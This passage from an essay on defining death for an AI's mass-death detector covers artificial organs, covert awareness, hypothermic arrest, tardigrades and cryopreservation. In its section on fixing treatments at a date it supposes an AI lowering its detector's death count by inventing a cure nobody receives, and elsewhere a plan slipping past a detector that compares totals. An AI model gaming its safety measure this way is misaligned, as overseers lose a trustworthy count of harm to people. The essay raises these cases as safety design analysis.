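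Surgeons have kept a man alive with no lungs in his body. *Bridge to transplant using a flow-adaptive extracorporeal total artificial lung system* (2026) describes how they removed both infected lungs and used an external system to oxygenate his blood and keep it flowing through his heart. Northwestern Medicine, where the surgeons work, reports that he lived this way for 48 hours before receiving new lungs. Two years later, his heart and lungs were working very well.

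Living without a pulse is more common than living without lungs. Many patients with heart failure live at home with an implanted pump that helps the left side of the heart. A continuous-flow pump spins instead of beating, so blood moves through the arteries in a nearly steady stream and the patient may have no pulse that can be felt. *Durable Mechanical Circulatory Support versus Organ Transplantation* reports survival rates for one such pump of 90% after six months, 84% after a year and 79% after two years.

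A total artificial heart replaces the whole organ. *The Total Artificial Heart* describes the BiVACOR, which moves blood with a magnetically suspended spinning disc. Patients with this device have a pulse only because engineers have programmed its motor to rapidly speed the disc up and slow it down. One Australian patient lived with it for 100 days before a transplant.

### Which tests these patients fail

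The American Heart Association's *CPR for Mechanical Circulatory Support* shows that a patient can have one of the two usual signs of a heartbeat without the other. A patient with a continuous-flow pump on the left side of the heart has no pulse, but an electrocardiogram still records the heart's electrical activity. A patient with a total artificial heart has a pulse but no electrical activity on the electrocardiogram. The table compares these patients with others.

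| Patient | Pulse | Electrical heartbeat | Breathes unaided | Blood flows | Brain works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna asleep, no machines | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuous-flow pump | often none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Total artificial heart with a pulse | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Both lungs removed, artificial lung | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No brain function, ventilated | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

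Only brain tests distinguish the man without lungs from the brain-dead patient. A detector that checked just pulse, heartbeat, breathing and blood flow would give the same results for both, although the man will return to daily life and most of the world's doctors would declare the patient dead.

Blood flow is the best of the simple bodily tests, and emergency medicine already relies on it. Rescuers who find an unresponsive person without a pulse would normally start chest compressions. If the person has a heart pump, the American Heart Association (2025) instead tells them to look for signs that blood is reaching the tissues and to listen for the pump's hum. These signs include normal skin colour and temperature, and colour returning promptly to skin after someone presses it. If any sign of adequate flow is present, rescuers should not compress the chest. The association changed the test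 because a heart pump can keep blood flowing without a pulse, and a detector's builders would also have to change their tests as machines change patients' bodies.

The circulatory condition in the American statute on death is similarly ambiguous. If "circulatory and respiratory functions" means those of the patient's own heart and lungs, a woman with an artificial heart and an artificial lung could meet the condition for death while awake and talking. She does not meet it if the phrase means the movement of blood and the exchange of gases. Only the second reading is sensible, and it is also easier to translate into a molecular model, because it requires oxygen to reach her cells but doesn't require any particular organ to deliver it.

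Self-maintenance is harder to test, because the machine and Anna's body share the work. The machine moves her blood and exchanges its gases, while her own cells burn fuel, repair tissue and fight bacteria. She would fail a test that required her to survive without equipment, but so would an astronaut on a spacewalk, and nobody thinks the astronaut is less alive for that. A coordinator at Johns Hopkins Medicine said of the burned girl that "she was still providing support for herself", and her heart recovered enough for doctors to remove the pump. A fair test would be based on what a body does for itself when it has support, but someone must decide how much support to allow.

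Some of these patients pass a more demanding test by taking part in decisions about their own treatment. The Hastings Center describes a man, RD, who was awake and alert on ECMO when a committee ruled out the lung transplant he needed. He was comfortable and wanted to stay on the machine. *From Bridge to Destination?* (2022) examines whether doctors may stop ECMO when such a patient objects. A detector could safely count anyone who objects to dying as alive, but many living people cannot object.

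### Awareness without behaviour

Some patients with brain injuries understand what people say to them but cannot move in response, a condition called cognitive motor dissociation. The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), pooled data on 353 adults collected at six centres in several countries between 2006 and 2023.

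Staff first examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within seven days, they gave the patient instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" or "open and close your hand" while recording brain activity. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, or both. Patients had cognitive motor dissociation if they showed no response to commands at the bedside but did show one in a brain recording.

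Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in a brain recording. Some of the 241 showed other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among the 140 whom the examination classed as in a coma or a vegetative state, 28 (20%) responded in the recording. *Can she hear me?*, a later overview, gives "up to 1 in 4" for vegetative patients, which is closer to the rate for all 241.

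A negative recording is weak evidence that a patient is unaware. Of another 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded in a recording. The tasks require several minutes of sustained attention, and the centres set their statistical thresholds high to avoid false positives.

The exact rate is uncertain. The patients were not a random sample, and the rate varied from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The two recording methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may fluctuate or that the methods measure different things, but unreliable tests would produce the same pattern.

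A follow-up gives some reason to doubt the EEG results. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms Recorded*, rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings from patients who had received no commands, so every positive result was false. Seven analyses flagged at most 6.9% of patients, but the other three flagged between 13.8% and 23.3%. The analysis with the highest rate is one that Bodien's team cites among its EEG methods.

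That analysis had treated related measurements as if they were independent, which made chance patterns look significant. After Gorenshtein's team corrected this error, the analysis flagged only 0.8% of new patients who had received no commands. It still detected 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between rest and imagined movement.

The false positives could account for some of Bodien's 60 patients, but probably not all. Among the 61 unresponsive patients tested only with fMRI, 11 (18%) responded, and a faulty EEG analysis can't explain those results. *Detecting cognitive motor dissociation by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* used a third method, which measures blood oxygen in the brain with light. Six months later, three of the seven patients with covert responses had recovered well, compared with one of the 32 others whom the researchers could still follow. Seven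 patients is a very small sample, but this difference would be surprising if the covert responses were only noise.

A detector that relies on behaviour would make worse mistakes than these doctors. All 241 unresponsive patients were alive by the circulatory and whole-brain criteria, whether or not they were aware. A detector that required a response to commands would count all of them as dead, along with everyone who is asleep. Behaviour could also make a dead man seem alive, if an AI answered his messages in his style for years.

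A detector that reads brain activity directly from a world model would not need a paralysed patient to move. But if its builders trained it on bedside diagnoses, some aware patients would be labelled unconscious in the training data. The detector might then learn to recognise the ability to respond instead of awareness, even with the whole brain available for inspection.

### Replacing the body one function at a time

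In all of these patients, the organism and the person are still together, but a thought experiment can separate them. Suppose surgeons gradually replace the functions of Anna's body while keeping her brain healthy and giving her some means of communicating.

They start by replacing her lungs and heart, as real surgeons have done. Anna is now an organism with some parts missing, but still the same person, with her memories and character intact. "Living human" could mean the organism or the person, and Anna is one either way. The same is true after dialysis replaces her kidneys and a drip replaces her gut.

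Machines next replace Anna's liver, glands and immune system. No present machine could do all of their work for long, so the experiment is fiction from here on. Anna still tells jokes, so anyone who thinks that "living human" names a person has no reason to change their answer. Those who think it names an organism may begin to disagree with each other. She may have stopped being an organism if that means a body that heals and defends itself as a whole. But if an organism is whatever a brain regulates, she remains one as long as her brain controls some muscles and reflexes.

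The surgeons then remove her limbs and trunk, and finally her skull and face, leaving only her brain in a vat. A pump supplies the brain with blood, and an implant lets it speak. An isolated brain seems no more an organism than an isolated kidney does. But this brain remembers Anna's childhood and asks how the operation went.

Animalism is the view that we are organisms. The philosopher Olson argues for it by pointing out that there is a human animal wherever he is. The animal has his brain, senses and education, so it seems to think whatever he thinks. If he were something other than that animal, two beings would be thinking his thoughts. Critics reply that his brain also seems to think, so the same reasoning could show that he is a brain.

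For an animalist, the voice from the vat is hard to explain. Francescotti (2021) describes the intuition that a brain kept working outside the body is a person, and the same person as before. Philosophers call such a person a "remnant person". If Anna is an organism and the brain is not, the voice belongs to somebody else. The surgeons would then have created a new person merely by cutting tissue away, and would destroy that person by putting the brain into a new head. Olson (2016) accepts that this is a serious problem with no really satisfying solution, but holds that it is just as serious for animalism's main rival.

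People who say we are minds can give the same answer at every step, because Anna's memories, character and consciousness continue throughout. They still have to explain how a woman who once had hands could become something that used to be only a part of her. Like supporters of a consciousness-based criterion for death, they also have to accept that a patient in a permanent vegetative state is no longer one of us.

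It may also be indeterminate whether "living human" refers to the organism or the person. People learned the phrase in a world where the two always came together, just as physicists learned the word "mass" from slow bodies, and their usage may not extend to a brain in a vat. This seems the most plausible account of the last steps, because someone could know every fact about the brain and its pump and still be unsure what to call it. It is much less plausible for patients on ECMO, whom everybody calls alive.

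The choice also affects which object a detector should count. Suppose surgeons remove Anna's brain in a single operation and keep it working, while a ventilator sustains the rest of her body, as ventilators have sustained some patients long after brain death. A detector of minds would count the brain, but a detector of organisms would count the body if it classified a body without a brain as an organism. Both would report one living human, so their totals would not reveal that they had counted different objects.

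A detector that accepts either a mind or an organism would count two living humans. If it compared only totals, it would not flag a plan that separated half of humanity in this way and killed everyone else. This is one reason to track individuals, as the death count D does. But tracking Anna through the operation requires deciding whether she went with the brain or stayed with the body.

### Where the patient ends and the machine begins

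A machine can make it unclear which matter belongs to Anna even when her brain stays in her body. During ECMO, some of her blood is always in plastic tubing outside her skin. If she ends at her skin, blood stops being part of her when it enters the tubing and becomes part of her again when it returns moments later. If she extends as far as her blood does, the tubing is inside her. If she includes everything that keeps her alive, the pump and its power supply are part of her too.

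This affects rules that protect people's boundaries, an idea that davidad's property Q builds on. A rule that forbade only intrusions through the skin would permit someone to unplug Anna's pump from the wall. Including the pump in her boundary fixes this, but then a nurse who replaces a worn-out pump would count as removing part of a patient.

Prediction alone would not settle where to draw the line. Suppose the hospital loses power, and the battery in Anna's pump is equally likely to last until morning or to fail during the night. If it fails, she dies. Someone who knows the position of every molecule inside her skin still has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she will survive, and reading the battery's charge removes that uncertainty. So a description of Anna that predicts its own future has to include the battery. On another night it would have to include the hospital's generator, and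 during a long power cut, the lorry bringing fuel.

Now suppose Anna and a second patient, Ben, depend on the same battery. Either both survive the night or both die, so one bit is enough to describe what happens to them. An AI that grouped matter by whether it survives or fails together might represent Anna, Ben and their equipment as one living thing. If twenty patients depended on the same generator, the AI could count the whole ward as one living thing and report a single death if the generator failed.

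Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of meaningful information also depends on the system's boundary. Suppose a controller on Anna's machine adjusts the oxygen supply to match her blood. If the system ends at her skin, this match is a correlation between the system and its surroundings. Scrambling it would harm her, so it counts as meaningful information. If the system includes the machine, the match is internal and the measure leaves it out, so the value changes without any physical change.

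People count conjoined twins as two people even when the twins share a bloodstream, which suggests that people ordinarily count others by their brains or minds. They do not normally count patients by their equipment. A model that counted by brains or minds would count Anna and Ben as two wherever their blood was, even if they shared a pump. It could leave the edge of each body vague, because it would only need to find each working brain and track it over time.

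## Suspended animation: a stopped body that can restart

A world model that finds each working brain and tracks it over time would lose track of Anna if her brain stopped for half an hour and then started again. Surgeons sometimes cause such a stop on purpose. Suppose Anna has a dangerous bulge in the arch of her aorta, the large artery that carries blood from the heart. The surgeons can't replace part of the arch while blood is flowing through it, so they cool her until her brain's electrical activity disappears and then stop her circulation. While they sew, she has no heartbeat, breath or measurable brain activity. Afterwards they warm her, and she wakes with her memories intact.

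Nobody thinks the surgeons killed Anna and brought her back to life. But a doctor who knew nothing about the operation and examined her halfway through would find none of the usual signs of life.

### What "dead" adds to "stopped"

Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, looks for the minimum a creature must understand to have any concept of death. She starts from seven ideas that psychologists use to test how well children understand death, including that all living things die and that bodily breakdown causes death. She drops five. For example, if we discovered that some people would live forever, the news that Smith had died would still mean what it means now. The two remaining ideas are that a dead being no longer functions and that it cannot recover.

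Monsó defines a dead being as one that we would expect to have the functions characteristic of living beings, but that lacks them and cannot regain them. A stone doesn't count as dead because we don't expect it to have those functions. The inability to regain them distinguishes death from sleep, so an animal that expects a motionless companion to get up at any moment hasn't understood that the companion is dead. Monsó doesn't specify which functions count, so a Christian who believes that the mind survives death and an atheist who doesn't can share the concept.

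Anna meets the first condition during her operation but not the second. A detector that looked only for stopped hearts and inactive brains would wrongly report a death in every such operation. Ants make a similar mistake. Monsó explains that they remove dead nestmates because dead ants give off oleic acid, and that they also carry out a live ant if an experimenter has sprayed it with the acid. A stopped heart is much better evidence of death than oleic acid, but it doesn't prove that someone has died.

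### Surgery on a silent brain

Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, monitored 109 patients as surgeons cooled them for this kind of operation. The EEG changed in stages and became silent at an average of 17.8 °C, measured in the upper throat behind the nose. Only 60% of patients had a silent EEG by the time they reached 18 °C or had cooled for 30 minutes, and silence was certain only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes of cooling.

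Some surgeons therefore watch the EEG rather than a thermometer. Murashita and Pochettino describe a series of 157 patients, most of them monitored by EEG, in which the surgeon kept cooling until no waves appeared before stopping the circulation. *Electrocerebral Silence Versus Rectal Temperature to Start the Circulatory Arrest* reports another series, in which the circulation was stopped for 33 minutes on average and 74 minutes at most.

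The brain's chemistry continues even when the EEG is silent. Cold cells still use oxygen, only more slowly, so the surgeons have limited time. *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* puts the safe limit for the brain at 30 to 40 minutes. Surgeons now often operate at warmer temperatures while pumping blood to the brain, and *Cerebral Protection Strategies and Stroke in Surgery* reports that guidance no longer recommends deep cooling alone for tears in the first part of the aorta. Stopping all blood flow is thus becoming less common, but long experience has shown that people can recover from it.

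### Accidents and emergencies

Some people have recovered from a similar state after falling into icy water or lying under snow. Their hearts had stopped, sometimes for hours, but the cold had reduced their brains' need for oxygen before the damage became too great. Emergency doctors are therefore reluctant to declare a very cold person dead before warming them.

A man pulled from a frozen lake is harder to classify than Anna. Her surgeons know when her circulation stopped and have good reason to expect her to recover. His rescuers may not know whether his heart stopped before or after his brain cooled. Two such men could look the same to them, although only one can recover. The difference lies partly in the condition of their cells, which a molecular model could represent even if the rescuers can't see it.

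Surgeons in Baltimore tried to produce this state in people whose hearts had stopped from blood loss after wounds such as gunshots or stabbings. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Emergency Preservation and Resuscitation (EPR) for Cardiac Arrest From Trauma (EPR-CAT)* describes their technique. If standard emergency treatment fails, doctors pump ice-cold salt water into the aorta to cool the brain below 10 °C. They repair the wounds while the patient is cold, then use a heart-lung machine to warm the patient and restore circulation.

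Experiments on large animals had been promising. According to *Emergency preservation and resuscitation for cardiac arrest from trauma* (2022), animals cooled to 10 °C could go up to two hours without circulation and still recover normal brain function. An earlier review, *Trauma care*, reports long-term survival above 75% in animals with otherwise fatal wounds.

The results of the human trial remain unknown, so nobody can yet cite it as evidence that people recover from two hours without circulation. The trial was meant to compare ten cooled patients with ten who received standard care. Medical Brief's *Trial places humans in suspended animation for the first time* reports that the trial's leader, Samuel Tisherman, confirmed that his team had cooled at least one patient but would not say how many survived. Syfrah (2010), a copy of the trial's registry entry last updated in December 2025,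 lists the trial as terminated. It gives a start date of October 2016 and an end date of 21 November 2025, but no results or reason for the termination. Remondelli, Nye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency preservation and resuscitation in exsanguination cardiac arrest*, still consider the technique a possible treatment for soldiers who can't reach a surgeon in time.

### Animals that dry out or freeze

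Some animals shut down more completely than any surgical patient. Tardigrades, eight-legged animals usually less than a millimetre long, can lose nearly all their water and curl into a dry pellet with no detectable metabolism. Some revive when water returns, even after years. The North American wood frog survives winters with much of its body water frozen. Its heart stops while it is frozen and restarts when it thaws in spring.

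The tardigrade is a harder case than Anna for anyone who defines life by activity. Anna's cells keep burning fuel slowly throughout her operation, so someone could say that her life had only slowed down. A dry tardigrade is barely more active than a dry speck of dead tissue. It differs from the dead tissue in its structure, which allows its activity to resume once it is wet.

### Alive, dead or neither

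Philosophers disagree about how to describe an organism in this state. They could agree on every fact about the tardigrade's molecules and on what will happen if someone adds water, and still describe it differently.

The philosopher Steven Luper holds that suspended organisms are alive. On his view, being alive means having the capacity for vital activities such as metabolism, whether or not the organism is using it. Dying means losing that capacity. This fits the way people normally use "dead", and it preserves the idea that to die is to stop being alive. By this account, Anna is alive throughout her operation because her body can resume these activities.

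It is hard to decide what counts as a capacity. The tardigrade needs only water, but Anna needs a surgical team and a heart-lung machine. If help from a machine is allowed, one could also say that a fresh corpse has the capacity to live if some future machine could repair it. Luper's view therefore needs a limit on outside help, and biology may not provide one.

Someone could instead say that suspended organisms are dead, because life is an activity that has stopped in them, and whatever was once alive and no longer is must be dead. Reviving a tardigrade would then bring it back from the dead. An observer can apply this view without predicting anything, which is an advantage. But it implies that Anna died on the operating table, even though she recovered and went home to her family. It also gives up the second part of Monsó's concept, that death is irreversible. One can use "dead" this way,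 but the word would then no longer name what people fear or what a detector of mass death should prevent.

Fred Feldman, another philosopher of death, takes the third position, that suspended organisms are neither alive nor dead. Their vital activities have stopped, so they are not alive, but they can live again, so they are not dead. This view fits both intuitions, but it means that dying can no longer be defined as ceasing to be alive. A tardigrade that dries out ceases to be alive but doesn't die until something else happens, such as someone crushing it, and by then it is already not alive. It also sounds odd to say that Anna was not alive for half an hour.

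None of these positions gives an AI a reason to change its predictions. A world model can record whether a body is working and whether it could work again, and these two facts are enough to state all three views. Luper's view seems best for a detector, because it counts Anna as someone a plan could still kill. If the detector's builders preferred Feldman's view, they would have to count a move from suspended to dead as a death. Otherwise, a plan could cut the power during Anna's operation without adding to the death count.

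### Will not restart, or cannot restart

Saying that a dead being "cannot recover" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the stop is permanent or that it is irreversible. A stop is permanent if it will not be reversed and irreversible if it cannot be. Every irreversible stop is permanent, but a reversible stop can also be permanent, simply because nobody tries to reverse it.

Suppose Anna's and Ben's hearts both stop at noon, and their bodies are in the same condition. Ben has refused resuscitation, so the doctors do not treat him, and they declare him dead at 12:05. They treat Anna, and her heart restarts at 12:06. Ben's heart had stopped permanently, but it may not have stopped irreversibly when the doctors declared him dead, because treatment might have restarted it too.

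Doctors have practical reasons to accept the weaker standard. The surest way to find out whether Ben's heart can restart is to try to restart it, which he has refused. Waiting until no treatment could work would take much longer, and no one knows exactly how long. It would also ruin organs that he may have wanted to donate. Without circulation, his brain will soon pass the point of recovery, so the declaration comes at most a little early.

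Critics object that whether Ben is dead should not depend on what his doctors intend. If the doctors changed their minds at six minutes past and revived him, they would have to say that he had never been dead. Defenders can accept this, because a declaration of permanence is partly a prediction and can be wrong. But the objection shows that the state of Ben's molecules at five past twelve is not enough to determine whether his stop is permanent.

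The dry tardigrade shows more plainly why permanence is a weak standard for death. If no rain ever reaches the tardigrade, it has stopped permanently, so it died on the day it dried out. But rain ten years later would mean it had not died that day, and it seems strange that later weather should decide this. Permanence works better as a rule for doctors, who deal with warm bodies that decay quickly, than as an account of what death is.

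The cases come apart as follows. "Could restart" refers to what treatment or favourable conditions could achieve in 2026.

| Body | Working now | Will restart | Could restart | Dead if the stop must be permanent | Dead if it must be irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna during cold surgery | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben, five minutes after his heart stopped | no | no | possibly | yes | possibly not |
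| Dry tardigrade that never gets wet | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Skeleton | no | no | no | yes | yes |

### Hearts that restart by themselves

A declaration of permanence also assumes that the heart won't restart without help. Dhanani, Hornby and colleagues tested this assumption in *Resumption of Cardiac Activity after Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Measures* (2021), a study at 20 intensive care units in Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands. They followed 631 adults who died after doctors withdrew life support as planned, without attempting resuscitation. For 480 of them, the team had complete recordings of the heart's electrical activity and of the blood pressure inside an artery.

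The researchers counted a restart if the pulse disappeared for at least a minute and then returned for at least one heartbeat. This happened in 67 of the 480 patients (14%). The longest pause before a restart was 4 minutes 20 seconds. The median restart lasted 3.9 seconds, though one lasted more than 13 minutes. Bedside staff noticed very few of them, and the recordings confirmed their reports in only five patients. The Ottawa Hospital's *When Is Dead Really Dead?* (2021) adds that nobody regained consciousness or sustained circulation.

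Most organ donation protocols require doctors to wait five minutes after the pulse stops, but some require only two and others ten. The study supports a five-minute wait. Of the 77 restarts in these patients, 22 came after a pause of two minutes or more, so a two-minute wait would sometimes have been too short. No restart came after a pause of more than five minutes in the 432 patients whom the team recorded for half an hour after the declaration of death. Because the sample is limited, Dhanani and colleagues conclude only that the chance of a later restart is probably below 1%.

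The result applies to patients whom doctors had stopped treating. After failed resuscitation, the longest reported pause before a heart restarted unaided is ten minutes. Nobody in the study tried to restart the patients' hearts, so the result supports the claim that the stop was permanent but provides no evidence that it was irreversible, meaning that the hearts couldn't have been restarted.

The recordings also show that the heart often doesn't stop at a single moment. The last electrical beat coincided with the last pulse in only 19% of patients. In 7%, electrical activity continued for more than half an hour after the pulse stopped. A detector based on electrical activity could therefore record some deaths more than half an hour later than one based on the pulse.

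### Pig brains and restarted donors

Researchers at Yale University have tested how much function can return after circulation stops. In the BrainEx experiments, they took pig brains from a slaughterhouse and, hours after the animals died, pumped an artificial fluid carrying oxygen and protective drugs through the blood vessels. Cells resumed some of their metabolism, vessels responded to drugs, and neurons in tissue samples could still fire. The team saw none of the organised, brain-wide electrical activity that would be a sign of possible awareness.

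Their later system, OrganEx, pumped a similar fluid through whole pigs whose hearts had been stopped for some time. It restored some cellular functions in several organs, including the heart, liver and kidneys. Remondelli and colleagues discuss both systems as possible aids to emergency preservation.

These pigs did not come back to life, because working cells don't amount to a working brain, just as a vat of living tissue isn't a living human. But the experiments don't show that the brains were beyond recovery either. The BrainEx fluid contained drugs that suppress the firing of neurons, which may partly explain the lack of organised activity. The safest conclusion is that many brain cells remain recoverable for longer than doctors once assumed. Nobody knows whether a whole brain can recover after so long at body temperature.

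Hospitals face the same issue when surgeons use a pump to restore blood flow in organ donors after doctors declare them dead. This procedure is called normothermic regional perfusion, and surgeons first block the arteries that lead to the brain. It keeps the organs in better condition and lets surgeons check how well the organs work. In some cases the heart beats again inside the donor's chest.

Critics object that this reverses the donor's death. Defenders answer that only circulation to the brain matters, because without it neither consciousness nor breathing can return. Critics reply that the surgeons have to block the arteries to the brain to make sure it doesn't recover, so they may be helping to cause the death that was supposed to have already happened.

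The defenders' best response is that the brain would have had no circulation anyway, since the donor or family had decided against resuscitation, so blocking the arteries leaves the brain as it would have been without the donation. This answer is reasonable if death requires only a permanent stop, but weaker if it requires an irreversible one, because warm blood might still restore some brain function a few minutes after the heart stops. Defenders who give this answer also concede that the brain's circulation is what matters, which is close to giving up the circulatory criterion.

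### The same molecules, a different verdict

Defining death as irreversible makes a person's status depend on what other people could do. Let n be the molecular state of a body and T the set of available treatments. Let dead(n, T) be 1 if the body has stopped working and no treatment in T can restart it, and 0 otherwise. Adding treatments to T can change dead(n, T) from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1.

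Before surgeons had heart-lung machines, nobody could have restarted a body in the state that Anna's was in halfway through her operation, so it would have counted as dead. In 2026 such a body counts as alive, although its molecules may be in exactly the same arrangement. So no rule that uses only n can reproduce the concept. The earlier calculation of a boundary between living and dead cells had a similar gap, because its result depended on which controls the researcher allowed.

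A world model can still represent the concept, since a model of the whole world also includes hospitals, equipment and medical knowledge. But whether one body is alive would then depend on facts far from it. If a researcher in Baltimore discovered how to revive people after three hours without circulation, a body in an Oslo hospital could go from counting as dead to counting as alive, even though the discovery had no physical effect on it.

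If we allowed every treatment that anyone will ever invent, the verdict would no longer depend on present technology, but it would depend on a forecast, and experts differ greatly about such forecasts. McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American physicians how likely it is that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information in the brain for future revival. Their median answer was 25.5%. If a detector had to wait until this kind of uncertainty was resolved, we could not use it today to predict how many people a plan would kill.

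A changing T is also dangerous when an AI can do medical research. Suppose a plan would stop a million hearts, and the AI discovers a treatment that could restart them. If the detector uses whatever treatments exist at the time, the discovery alone reduces the number of deaths it counts, so the AI could improve its score even if nobody ever receives the treatment.

### Fixing the technology at a date

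The builders could prevent this by fixing T. For example, they could define a body as dead if it has stopped working and no treatment available on 1 January 2026 could restart it. Whether a body counts as dead would then depend only on n, as a molecular rule requires, and later discoveries could not change the answer. This is a good reply to the claim that irreversibility makes the concept hopelessly unstable.

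A date alone doesn't determine which treatments are available, because hospitals differ, and so do shifts within one hospital. In the Baltimore trial, eligible patients could be cooled only if trained staff were there, and otherwise could join the comparison group. Two people with the same wounds could therefore have had different treatments available on different nights. The builders could choose the best-equipped hospital in the world as their standard. A climber whose heart has just stopped on a remote mountain would then count as alive for a while, even though no one could reach him. That error would matter little, because his body would soon decay past the point where any hospital could help.

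No one knows exactly what the treatments of 2026 could achieve. The trial that might have shown whether people can recover from deep emergency cooling ended without published results. Fixing the date at 2026 determines the correct answer, but the AI would still have to work out that answer from its model of the body, and people would have few cases to check the AI's answer against.

The more serious problem is that the rule would become outdated and fail to protect people whom newer medicine can save. If its builders had chosen 1940, a detector using the rule today would classify Anna as dead during her operation. If a plan cut the power to every operating theatre, the detector would not count her among its victims. A rule fixed in 2026 could make the same mistake in 2040 about patients whom surgeons by then routinely stop for six hours.

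This may be tolerable for a detector that people use for a few years, since they can review the date and add new treatments that doctors actually use. AI could speed up medicine enough to require frequent reviews. But someone outside the AI would make each change, so the AI could not lower its own death count by inventing treatments. A fixed date with regular reviews is therefore better than a date that never changes or one that moves automatically.

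Unlike a doctor, a detector that examines whole trajectories can also check whether a stopped body starts again later in the AI's prediction. Anna's does, so she counts as alive during the operation. If a plan stops everyone's heart and provides nobody to restart them, the detector counts everyone as dead, even if a treatment could have saved them. This detector applies the permanent standard, which here protects people better than the irreversible one.

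Looking ahead works only if the prediction extends far enough. If the trajectory ends in the middle of Anna's operation, the detector can't register that she wakes up. Her surgeons have less than an hour before brain damage begins, so a prediction that covers the next day would be enough. For a body stored below freezing, the prediction might have to cover centuries.

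## Cryopreservation: stored structure without activity

A body can last for centuries only if cold almost stops its chemistry. Cooling to 18 °C, as in Anna's operation, only slows it. Below about −130 °C, molecules can barely move past one another, so a body stored there hardly changes over centuries. Some people arrange for such storage, known as cryonics, after their legal death, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. A stored body has no heartbeat, metabolism or brain activity, so if anything of the person is left, it must be in the arrangement of the tissue.

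### Ice and glass

Slow freezing badly damages tissue. Ice usually forms first in the fluid between the cells. Because ice is nearly pure water, salts concentrate in the remaining liquid, which draws water out of the cells. The cells shrink, and eventually their membranes break. According to a 1994 article in *Cryonics* by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, most freeze-tolerant animals reach this limit when about 65% of their body water has frozen. The crystals also push the tissue apart. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes electron micrographs of slowly frozen rabbit brains, in which large ice cavities grossly distort the tissue.

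Vitrification avoids ice by turning the liquid in the tissue into a glass. Technicians replace much of the water with cryoprotectants, chemicals that hinder crystallization, and then cool the tissue quickly. The liquid thickens until it sets, but its molecules stay disordered, as they are in a liquid. But cryoprotectants are toxic in high concentrations, and the glass cracks if it cools or warms unevenly.

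Rewarming is harder than cooling. *Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reports that in rat kidneys loaded with one cryoprotectant mixture, ice can form between −41 °C, the mixture's melting point, and −128 °C, where the mixture turns to glass. A kidney has to cool through this range at 2 °C a minute or faster and rewarm at about 50 °C a minute, so cooling can take about 44 minutes but rewarming has to take less than two. Heat applied to the surface would not reach the middle of a large organ in time. The team therefore filled the blood vessels with iron oxide nanoparticles and heated them with an alternating magnetic field to warm the whole kidney at once.

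### What has worked again after storage

Human embryos have survived the longest storage. CBS News' *Baby born from decades-old frozen embryo* (2025) reports that a boy was born in Ohio from an embryo stored for 11,148 days, which his parents' doctor called a record. *Baby born from embryo frozen for 30 years* adds that a girl from the same treatment was born in 1994, so the siblings are about 31 years apart. A human organism can evidently stop developing for three decades and then continue. But an embryo at this stage has no brain, so its survival is not evidence about whether memories would survive.

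Han and colleagues stored rat kidneys at −150 °C for 1 to 100 days. They transplanted five of them into rats whose own kidneys they had removed, and all five rats survived the 30 days of the study. The kidneys worked poorly at first. Creatinine, a waste product that kidneys clear from the blood, peaked after two to three days and reached the normal range on day 23. The donors and recipients belonged to the same inbred strain, which avoided rejection.

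Researchers at the same university have since moved to pig kidneys, which are about the size of human ones. *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year* (Phelan, 2026) describes an October preprint in which they stored kidneys at −150 °C for months, and one kidney for more than a year. After transplantation, the kidneys regained their colour and produced urine. The researchers have not yet shown that these kidneys can keep a pig alive in the long term (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

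The experiment most relevant to a stored person used brain tissue. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026), German, Akdaş and colleagues cut 0.35 mm thick slices of adult mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They loaded the slices with a solution containing 59% cryoprotectants, cooled them to −196 °C, and kept them cold for ten minutes to seven days. After rewarming, the cells used oxygen, neurons fired, and signals crossed the synapses, the junctions between neurons.

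The team also tested long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense stimulation, which neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. At one type of synapse, the response rose to 138% of its starting level in vitrified slices and to 158% in fresh ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven vitrified and eight fresh slices, the team could easily have missed a real loss. They also did not test whether the synapses had kept what the mouse had learned, only whether they could still change.

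German and colleagues then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull and stored them at −140 °C for up to eight days. Only one attempt in three gave usable tissue. These brains had shrunk to about 70% of their normal mass before cooling. The team rewarmed them and examined slices, without reviving any mouse. Long-term potentiation matched that in fresh tissue, although excluding the failed attempts biased the results toward the best cases. The slices would have deteriorated within 10 to 15 hours anyway, so the team could not check for slower damage.

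Human brain tissue has passed a similar test on a small scale. In *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification*, researchers vitrified organoids, tiny pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. After rewarming the organoids, they recorded electrical activity similar to that of ones they had never cooled.

The only direct evidence that a memory can survive cryopreservation comes from worms. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes experiments in which the nematode *C. elegans* kept a learned behaviour after vitrification and revival. One of the paper's authors conducted the experiments, and nobody has independently repeated them. The worm has about 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

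Nobody has revived a human, or any other whole mammal past the embryo stage, from cryopreservation. Kidneys do not store memories, so even perfect recovery of a kidney would not show that a person's memories can be preserved, which is the hardest part of reviving someone.

### A criterion for every future technology

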